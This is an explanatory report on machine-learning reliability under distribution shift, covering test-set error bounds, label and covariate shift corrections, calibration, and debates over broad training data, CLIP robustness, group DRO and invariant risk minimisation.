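# The reliability of machine learning under uncertainty and distribution shift in high-stakes use

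## How a learned model can be accurate in testing and wrong in use

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that spots tumours in scans, engineers collect thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and a computer adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers match the labels. Medical image readers, driverless cars, weather forecasts and chatbots now depend on this method. Its results have a statistical guarantee only for cases like those used to train and test the model. The cases a model receives can change when hospitals buy new scanners or diseases become rarer or more common. Such changes can cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the statistical pattern of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. The model can then fail with no outward sign, and often with high confidence.

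Researchers start from the same statistical facts but disagree about the remedy. Some expect broader training data to make models reliable, while others want models that learn causes or are trained for the worst case. Others want models to estimate their own uncertainty and decline cases where it is high. Many safety engineers rely on the system around the model, and some critics hold that learned models should not yet have life-critical roles.

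### What a test proves

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. A *loss function* scores how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples, and an algorithm gradually changes the parameters to lower this score. A low score by itself is weak evidence that the model will be accurate on new examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a program could store every training example and look up the answers. It would be perfect on the training data but could only guess on everything else.

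So engineers hold some examples back. Suppose they keep n labelled cases that played no part in the training, and the model gets a fraction ê of them wrong. What they want to know is the true error e, the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh case from the same source. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 connects the two. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it in this form:

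P( |e − ê| ≥ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) ) ≤ δ

Here δ is the risk the tester will accept that the true error falls outside the margin. With 10,000 cases and δ at 5%, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69; dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136. If a model errs on 5% of the test cases, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that its true error is between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

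The bound holds for any model, from a vast network to a coin toss, because its assumptions concern the data and not the model's internal workings. The test cases must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from the distribution that the model will face in use, and the model must be final before anyone looks at the result.

Developers often break that last condition without noticing. If a team tries 20 models on one test set, each with an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one score is misleading is 64%. The risk is higher when the team uses each model's score to design the next one, because information about the test set then leaks into the design.

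The requirement of an identical distribution causes more trouble in practice. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, stresses that engineers infer a model's error on new cases from a test set rather than measure it directly. The inference is sound when they can sample deliberately from the population they care about. But much modern data is collected passively, such as text that people happened to publish or ratings of films that a recommender had chosen to show. In such data, a few items have many observations and most have very few. Nickel proves that no error estimate from these data, reweighted or not, can be valid for the vast majority of the system without strong assumptions about the world. The result depends on a demanding target, in which every possible pairing of user and film, or every possible fact, counts equally. A product that receives mostly popular questions can meet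 a less demanding standard, but a rare question can matter a great deal to the person who asks it.

Testing a model on ten thousand scans from one hospital bounds its error at that hospital during the years when the scans were collected. The bound does not apply to any other hospital, even one nearby. It would also hold even if the model relied on a *shortcut*, a feature such as a scanner's mark that predicts the disease in the training data and nowhere else.

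### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair splits in two ways, where the bar means "given":

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

In *covariate shift* the mix of inputs changes, p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts the risk of lung cancer from smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes the population's habits but not the risk that goes with each habit. Storkey notes that the shift would not harm the predictions of a model that had p(y|x) right everywhere. But real models are approximations that fit best where the training data were dense. A straight line fitted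 to a curve may predict well in the middle of the range and badly at the end where next year's cases fall.

In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers changes, p_train(y) ≠ p_use(y), while p(x|y) stays the same. This is the natural assumption when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an influenza epidemic, more patients have influenza, but their symptoms are much the same as those of influenza patients before the epidemic.

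*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, p_train(y|x) ≠ p_use(y|x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which differ by region, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change, so a patient with unchanged symptoms may have a different correct diagnosis after a revision.

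Real changes rarely fit neatly into one of these categories. Label shift also changes the mix of inputs, so an engineer who sees only unlabelled inputs from the field cannot tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) states that correction is impossible without an assumption about how p(x, y) changes, so any correction has to start with a judgement about what has stayed fixed. Attackers can also cause shift deliberately, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph of a school bus so that a network labels it an ostrich, but the concern here is natural change.

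### One test at two prevalences

Label shift can do serious damage even when the model behaves exactly as it did in testing. For example, a diagnostic model might have 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who do not). Suppose a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease develops the model, and a screening programme where 2% of people have it then adopts the model.

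| Per 1,000 people | Clinic, 20% prevalence | Screening, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positives | 180 | 18 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positives that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The last row is the most misleading because accuracy is 90% in both testing and use, so a manager who tracks only accuracy will not notice that five out of six alarms are false. Other scores do change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which draws on 30 medical image classification tasks, gives the example of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary score on which 1 is perfect, falls from 0.70 in development to 0.56 in deployment, although its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

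If the new prevalence is known, one can correct the model's probabilities by multiplying the probability of each answer by p_use(y)/p_train(y) and rescaling so that they add up to one. The probability that a positive result is correct then falls from 69% at the clinic to 16% in screening. If the prevalence is unknown, one can estimate it from the model's output. The share of people who test positive, q, equals 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, so π = (q − 0.1)/0.8. Screening yields 116 positives per 1,000 people, which gives a prevalence of 2%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* develops a general method for estimating label shift from a model's predictions, which does not require the model to be accurate or well calibrated.

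All of this assumes that p(x|y) does not change, which is a strong assumption in medicine. People found through screening often have earlier and fainter disease than people referred by a doctor, and when they do, sensitivity drops as well. Even the simple correction is not yet standard practice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, describes prevalence shift as a problem that common development workflows do not address sufficiently.

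### Reweighting the training data

For covariate shift the classic repair is *importance weighting*, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000. Each training example counts in proportion to how much commoner its input is in use than it was in training:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

The weight w(x) is p_use(x)/p_train(x), so averaging w(x) times the loss over the training distribution means summing p_train(x) · [p_use(x)/p_train(x)] · loss. The p_train(x) terms cancel, leaving the average loss in use. The engineer can therefore estimate the loss under the new conditions from old labels, using some unlabelled inputs from the field to estimate the weights.

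The cancellation requires p_train(x) to be above zero wherever p_use(x) is. Suppose a hospital trains a model on adults only, and a third of its future patients are children. The model errs on 4% of adults and 40% of children, so its true error in use will be 16%. The training data contains no children to reweight, and each adult receives a weight of two thirds, so the weighted estimate is 2.7%. This is lower than the unweighted estimate of 4% and about a sixth of the true error. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any classifier, the weighted estimate falls below the real risk whenever use includes cases outside the range of the training data.

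Fang and colleagues also show the failure in a toy experiment, where the task is to separate red from blue points spread over four squares. The training data come only from the two left-hand squares, but one labelled point from each of the four squares is also available. Importance weighting finds a good boundary for one arrangement of colours, because the pattern on the left happens to continue on the right, but fails completely for another. Their remedy adds the labelled points from the right-hand squares to the training data, and it succeeds in both cases. However, it needs labelled examples from the region the original training data did not cover, which importance weighting was meant to make unnecessary.

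Reweighting the training data to match the cases seen in use can be unreliable when some kinds of case are rare in the data. If children make up 1% of the training data and 20% of patients in use, each child is counted twenty times, so in a set of 10,000 cases, 100 children determine a fifth of the estimate. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a handful of examples, or even one, can dominate the result. The usual guarantees for the method require a limit on the average squared weight, which real data often fail to meet. Engineers also can't always tell which cases the data cover. Images have so many pixels that every picture is far from every other one, which makes it hard to define a region "covered" by the data.

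### The term that nobody can observe

Both repairs assume that some part of the relation between x and y is stable. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can guarantee without assuming so much. Let S be the source, where the labels come from, and T the target, where the model will work. Let H be the set of rules that the learning method can produce. Then for every rule h in H:

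ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error in use is at most the error on the source, plus a measure of how different the inputs are, plus a measure of whether any single rule could serve both places. (The full version has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The middle term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. Computing it requires no labels. In practice, engineers approximate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated divergence.

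The last term is different:

λ = the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any rule h* in H achieves

The term λ includes the target error, so estimating it usually requires labelled data from the target, but people use this theory because they have few or no such labels. As an extreme example, suppose a clinic swaps the meaning of the codes 0 and 1 in its records. The patients are the same, so d is zero, but a model that was perfect before the swap is wrong about everyone after it. Any rule that is right about a given share of the old records is wrong about the same share of the new ones, so λ equals 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

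Engineers cannot certify a model using only unlabelled inputs from the field, no matter how many they collect. They also need the right answers for some field cases, or an argument from knowledge of the subject that the same rule links inputs to answers in both testing and use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even a perfect match between test and field inputs might not be enough.

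The bound is an upper limit on error, so a high value does not predict failure. With a set of rules as flexible as deep neural networks, some pair of rules will often disagree far more in one setting than in the other, which pushes ½ d towards 1 and makes the limit too high to be useful. The bound can still show which evidence is missing, but few engineers could use it to sign off a product.

### Uncertainty and calibration

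If a guarantee does not hold under new conditions, it would help to know which individual predictions are doubtful. Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the world. Two patients with identical scans may have different outcomes, and more scans of the same type would not show which patient will do better. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because its training data included few similar cases. More data of the right kind reduces it.

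A single output can hide the difference. Suppose engineers fit several models to the same data, and each gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The total variance of the answer splits exactly:

total = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If every model gives 50%, the first part is 0.25 and the second, epistemic part is zero, since all the models rate the case a toss-up. If half of them give 0% and half give 100%, the first part is zero and the epistemic part is 0.25, so the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The averaged output is 50% in both cases. Under distribution shift, the split can miss this ignorance because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. On an unfamiliar input, they may all give the same wrong answer, leaving the measured epistemic part near zero where the real ignorance is greatest.

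*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files. An agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, answers are grouped into bins by confidence. The error is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If 80 of 100 answers at 90% confidence are correct, and 60 of 100 answers at 60% confidence are correct, the gaps are 0.10 and zero and the calibration error is 0.05.

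A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. So researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, usually with the *AUROC*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

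Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the data distribution. If the diagnostic model above attached 69% confidence to each positive result, it would be calibrated at the clinic but badly overconfident in screening. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of containing the true one, also assumes that past and future data are alike.

### When errors injure people

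In safety engineering, risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The tolerable level depends on the use and can be extremely low. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model for AI evaluation. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level*, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For functions in continuous operation, it requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and fewer than 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4, and each level is ten times stricter than the one before. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as an example that could need SIL 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as one that could need SIL 4. Such requirements have made commercial flying safer. At the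 2022 rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

An error rate of 5% counts as excellent for a learned model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The National Academies compare that with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems and judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

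The comparison is rough, because one figure is per picture and the other describes a whole subsystem over time. A car's camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 mistakes an hour. Most would do no harm, because the next picture corrects them or the object was nowhere near the road. Mistakes are more dangerous when they cluster, and distribution shift makes them cluster. If a vehicle of a type missing from the training data blocks the lane, the model may fail to detect it in every picture for as long as it is there.

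An average also hides how severe failures are. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that acts safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would otherwise score well. Ordinary held-out tests are also far too small to detect rare failures. Even if conditions never change, a model that fails once in 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 test cases without a failure. Its test record would then look the same as that of a model that fails once in a billion.

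## The view that broader training data brings reliability

If a model fails on inputs unlike its training data, an obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds of input. A hospital can add data from children to a training set of adults, and a car company can film in snow as well as sunshine. On this view, distribution shift is a problem mainly because the training data covers too few kinds of cases. With enough varied examples, few inputs in use would be unlike those in the training data.

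The argument has a sound statistical basis. Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned the right answers over the whole range of inputs. Large neural networks are flexible enough to learn very complicated relationships if they have examples from every part of that range.

Variety can also make shortcuts less useful. Suppose 80% of scans with one scanner's mark at a hospital show disease, compared with 20% of scans without it, because staff use that scanner for the sickest patients. At a second hospital the pattern is reversed. If engineers pool equal numbers of marked and unmarked scans from both hospitals, half of each group show disease. The mark alone does nothing to lower the loss, so training favours features that work at both hospitals. The mark stays useful, however, if the model can also tell which hospital a scan came from. Coverage offers less protection against concept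 shift, because old examples can have labels that are no longer correct, however many examples there are.

Engineers can broaden the training data by collecting it from more places or by *augmentation*, which adds altered copies of existing examples, such as blurred or recoloured photographs. The National Academies also list simulation and generative models as sources of training data. In *pretraining*, engineers train a model on a very large general dataset and then adapt it to the task. Most of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from image recognition, where researchers have tested thousands of models under the same shifts.

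### A rebuilt test set and a straight line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test images. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. If the distribution had stayed the same, chance would have moved the scores by only about one point.

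The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on new images than older ones did, which is evidence against the suspicion that their high scores came from tuning to the test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade, and if that tuning explained the newest models' scores, those models would have lost the most.

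The difficulty of the images explains more of the drop. The three test sets that Recht and colleagues built from the same pool of photographs differed in how many workers had agreed that each picture showed its object. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with the least agreement and rose by 2.1 points on the set with the most, although a manual review had removed wrong labels from all three. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched old and new images for agreement. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The models were therefore less fragile than they first seemed, but their scores still depended heavily on how clear the pictures were.

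Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. In one test, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classified images from 2016 to 2018 and were scored on the region of the world where they did worst. Ordinary accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy under this shift. Old and new methods fell on the same line, as did models with more or less training. The relation did not hold in every test, with tissue slides from a new hospital being one exception. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse it.

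Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Averaging over all the images gives:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to accuracy gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill, s. A second test set has its own μ and σ but the same s, so the two transformed accuracies lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. In this model, a classifier can improve under shift only by raising s, which improves its accuracy on both test sets. It would rise above the line only if the new images were less difficult for it than for other classifiers of the same skill.

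### Separating robustness from accuracy

Because better models usually do better everywhere, a high score on unfamiliar images does not show that a model is especially good at handling shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that takes account of this. They called it *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

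Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and the function β gives the accuracy under shift expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. If β is the line from the ImageNet replication, a model with 80% on the standard test should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second model with 84% on the standard test and 73% on the new one does better under shift, but its effective robustness is zero because 73% is the accuracy expected from its standard score.

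Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models, 86 of which used techniques intended to make them robust. Most of these techniques did not help with shifts between real photographs. Augmentation with artificial distortions often protected a model against artificial distortions, but this protection correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Augmentation helped more with some shifts than with others. On a test made of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, a model trained with one combination of augmentation methods scored 11.2 points above the line.

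Larger and more varied training sets were the only remedy that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. The best model on the rebuilt test was trained on 300 million extra images and cut the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had no effective robustness. Quantity alone did not explain the gains. When the team randomly discarded up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

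### CLIP and the source of its gains

The coverage view became much stronger in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP learned to match each image to its own caption rather than to the captions of other images. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and choosing the best match, so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

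In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on seven natural shifts and found that it reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. They then fitted a classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's training images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Of the seven shifted tests, only the rebuilt ImageNet test, which closely follows the original, showed a clear gain, and four showed losses. Adapting a broad model to a narrow dataset had helped mainly on images very similar to that dataset. Anyone who adapts a general model to one hospital's records may see the same result.

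*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) expresses the optimism that followed, that human-level robustness is possible with enough training data. But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and its use of language seemed a likely reason for its success. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its variety, captions during training, text prompts during use, and the matching loss.

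To isolate the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on these photographs with captions and others on the same photographs with plain class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds performed roughly equally well under shift, so the captions had added no robustness. The second experiment used 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. The researchers trained a network on the images alone, then taught it class names by simple word matching on about 11% of the captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Changes to the prompts and the loss did not explain CLIP's robustness gains either.

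Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly by letting engineers use varied images from the web without paying people to label them. The accuracies in these experiments were far below those of a product, but the comparisons were well controlled and gave consistent results.

The size of CLIP's advantage is less certain. Effective robustness depends on which test counts as "ordinary", and ImageNet is not an ordinary test for a model trained on the whole web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) compared models after accounting for their accuracy on several tests, chosen to cover the training data of all the models, and found that CLIP's advantage shrank. On this measure, much of CLIP's apparent robustness to unfamiliar images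 was good performance on a wider range of familiar ones.

### Does the web already contain the test?

The main objection to the coverage view is that CLIP's scores might show only that it had trained on the kind of image in the test. Researchers had chosen sketches and paintings as tests because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but the web, where CLIP's training images came from, contains many of both.

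Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that near copies of test images in the training data explained little of CLIP's gain on sketches. They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, removed 8.3 million images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend among ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% for a model with the same accuracy on ordinary test images.

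However, a model can learn about sketches of dogs from sketches of cats, and the filter had left many sketches in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand as photographs, *renditions* (mainly sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. They used these labels to train classifiers, which sorted 200 million LAION images, and kept only the images the classifiers could place with 98% precision. This produced collections of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images.

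| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. As training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs still scored only about 40% as well on most rendition tests as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

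This is strong evidence because the team changed the training data directly rather than comparing models that differed in many ways. It covers one kind of shift and a fairly small version of CLIP, although the steady ratio suggests that more photographs alone would not change the result. The filter had 98% precision, so about one "photograph" in fifty could have been something else, and a perfect filter might have lowered the score on renditions further.

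### Coverage as the aim

Supporters of broad data can accept all these numbers and still reject the word "illusion". A patient has no reason to prefer a doctor who must work out a rare disease from first principles over one who recognises it from having seen it before. If the web contains the cases that models used to fail on, then training on the web has solved a practical problem. In the experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given score, so the broad data had made the new style easier to learn.

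Broadening the training data works well for conditions that engineers can name in advance. They can check whether the data includes children or snow, and add examples if it does not. It works less well for conditions that nobody has listed. The National Academies describe anticipating how novelty will enter a system's surroundings as a key challenge for designers of systems that operate in open worlds.

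Covering rare cases and combinations of conditions also takes a lot of data. If an event appears in one image per million, engineers need about 100 million random images to expect 100 examples. If a road scene varies in five ways, such as weather and road type, with ten possibilities for each, there are 100,000 combinations. A model would not need examples of them all if it could combine what it had learned about each condition separately. The 2023 experiment did not settle whether CLIP can do this, for example by learning about sketches of dogs from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

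The best recent evidence for the coverage view comes from images that the web almost certainly lacks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that the distortions in older tests, such as blur and noise, are already common in web data, so they designed six stranger ones. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches, or "stickers". They compared 58 vision models and the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 people tested in a laboratory.

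A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models at recognising distorted images. In this test, the best model roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three, including the stickers. This result is hard to explain by the presence of those distortions in the training data, and it suggests that varied training can produce features that remain useful outside that data. But the comparison favours the models because the researchers chose the best of many separately for each condition, whereas a hospital or carmaker has to choose one model before it knows which conditions will arise.

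Individual models could still fail badly. One large model, first trained on two billion web images, scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures in 16 broad classes. On pictures with stickers, it scored 24.6%, averaged over five levels of severity, the hardest of which were meant to be nearly impossible. After further training on images with the same six distortions, it reached 67.4%. Broader training data had again worked, but only once someone knew which distortions to include. Li and colleagues also found that people and models tended to make mistakes on different images, so a person may not be able to guess from the pictures which ones a model will get wrong.

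## The view that models must learn causes or prepare for the worst case

Adding varied data works best for conditions that someone thought to include. Some researchers see a deeper fault in the training objective. Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation*, pools the examples and looks for the lowest average loss, so it rewards any correlation that holds in the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can score well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

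One proposed remedy for distribution shift is to train a model for the worst of a set of possible conditions. Another is to look for relations that stay the same as conditions change, in the hope that they are causal. There are good arguments for both, but ordinary training has been hard to beat in most tests on real data.

### Training for the worst group

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector learns from 1,000 pictures of people, 950 of them on marked crossings and 50 elsewhere. It could learn to rely heavily on the painted stripes (rule A) or to rely on the shape of the body (rule B).

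| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed on crossings (of 950) | 19 (2%) | 57 (6%) |
| People missed elsewhere (of 50) | 30 (60%) | 4 (8%) |
| Average error | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Error where half the people are off crossings | 31% | 7% |

Ordinary training selects rule A because its average error is lower. The small size of the second group makes this worse, but the same problem can arise when the groups are equal in size. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example in which one rule has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has no error in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. The second rule has the lower average error, 0.25 compared with 0.3. Choosing the first would reduce the error in the worse half from 0.5 to 0.3 but raise it in the other half from 0 to 0.3.

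*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the average with the worst case. The engineer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ)] ]

where E_Q is the expected value under the distribution Q. The difficulty lies in choosing 𝒬. Suppose it contains every reweighting of the training data that counts an example up to twenty times. The worst case is then the average loss on the hardest 5% of examples. If 3% of the labels are wrong, more than half of those hard examples could be mistakes, and the model would sacrifice accuracy elsewhere to fit them.

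Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) avoided such implausible cases in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by using groups that people had defined from knowledge of the problem. In *group DRO*, 𝒬 contains every mixture of the groups. A weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the inner maximum is the worst group's loss.

They tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading feature usually goes with the answer. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

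| | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The new objective did not achieve this by itself. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, and a model with no training loss is optimal for both the average and the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO to that point, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 41.1%. It outperformed ordinary training only when they stopped training early or strongly penalized large parameters, so that the model could not fit every example and had to trade off performance between groups. Under the same restrictions, ordinary training fit the small groups poorly, and its worst-group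 accuracy on Waterbirds fell as low as 6.7%.

These gains are large compared with the loss of one to four points of average accuracy. But the method needs a group label for every training example, which in CelebA means 162,770 labels, although it needs none when the model is in use. It also protects only against new mixtures of groups already in the data. A detector trained this way on people at crossings and elsewhere has no guarantee for people in wheelchairs if none of the training pictures shows a wheelchair.

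### Looking for relations that do not change

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted models to remain reliable outside the range of their training data. They start with data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or years, and argue that engineers destroy useful information when they shuffle the data together. A correlation whose strength varies between environments is probably not causal.

One of their examples has a cause x₁, an outcome y and an effect x₂. Think of a dose of poison, the severity of the illness and a blood marker. Severity equals the dose plus noise, and the marker equals severity plus noise of variance 1. In the first environment the dose and the noise in severity each have variance 10, and in the second each has variance 20. The best linear predictions from both inputs are

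first environment: ŷ = 0.09 x₁ + 0.91 x₂

second environment: ŷ = 0.05 x₁ + 0.95 x₂

The first two formulas put nearly all the weight on the marker, and the weights differ between environments. The best prediction from the dose alone is ŷ = x₁ in both. If a new laboratory reports the marker on another scale, the first two formulas can be wrong by any amount, but the third is unaffected. Worst-case training over the two environments does not find the third formula. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimising any such average gives a formula that relies mainly on the marker.

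However, the stable formula is much less accurate as long as the marker works. In the first environment, using the dose alone leaves a squared error of 10, compared with about 0.9 for using both inputs. Anyone who gives up the marker accepts about eleven times the squared error today to protect against a change that may never come.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is a way to find stable relations when nobody has listed the causes, as with the pixels of an image. One part of the model, Φ, turns the input into features, and a second part, w, turns the features into an answer. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the method solves:

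minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best possible second part for Φ in every training environment

This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice the engineer adds a penalty that grows when a small change to w would lower the loss in some environment. A number λ sets the penalty's strength.

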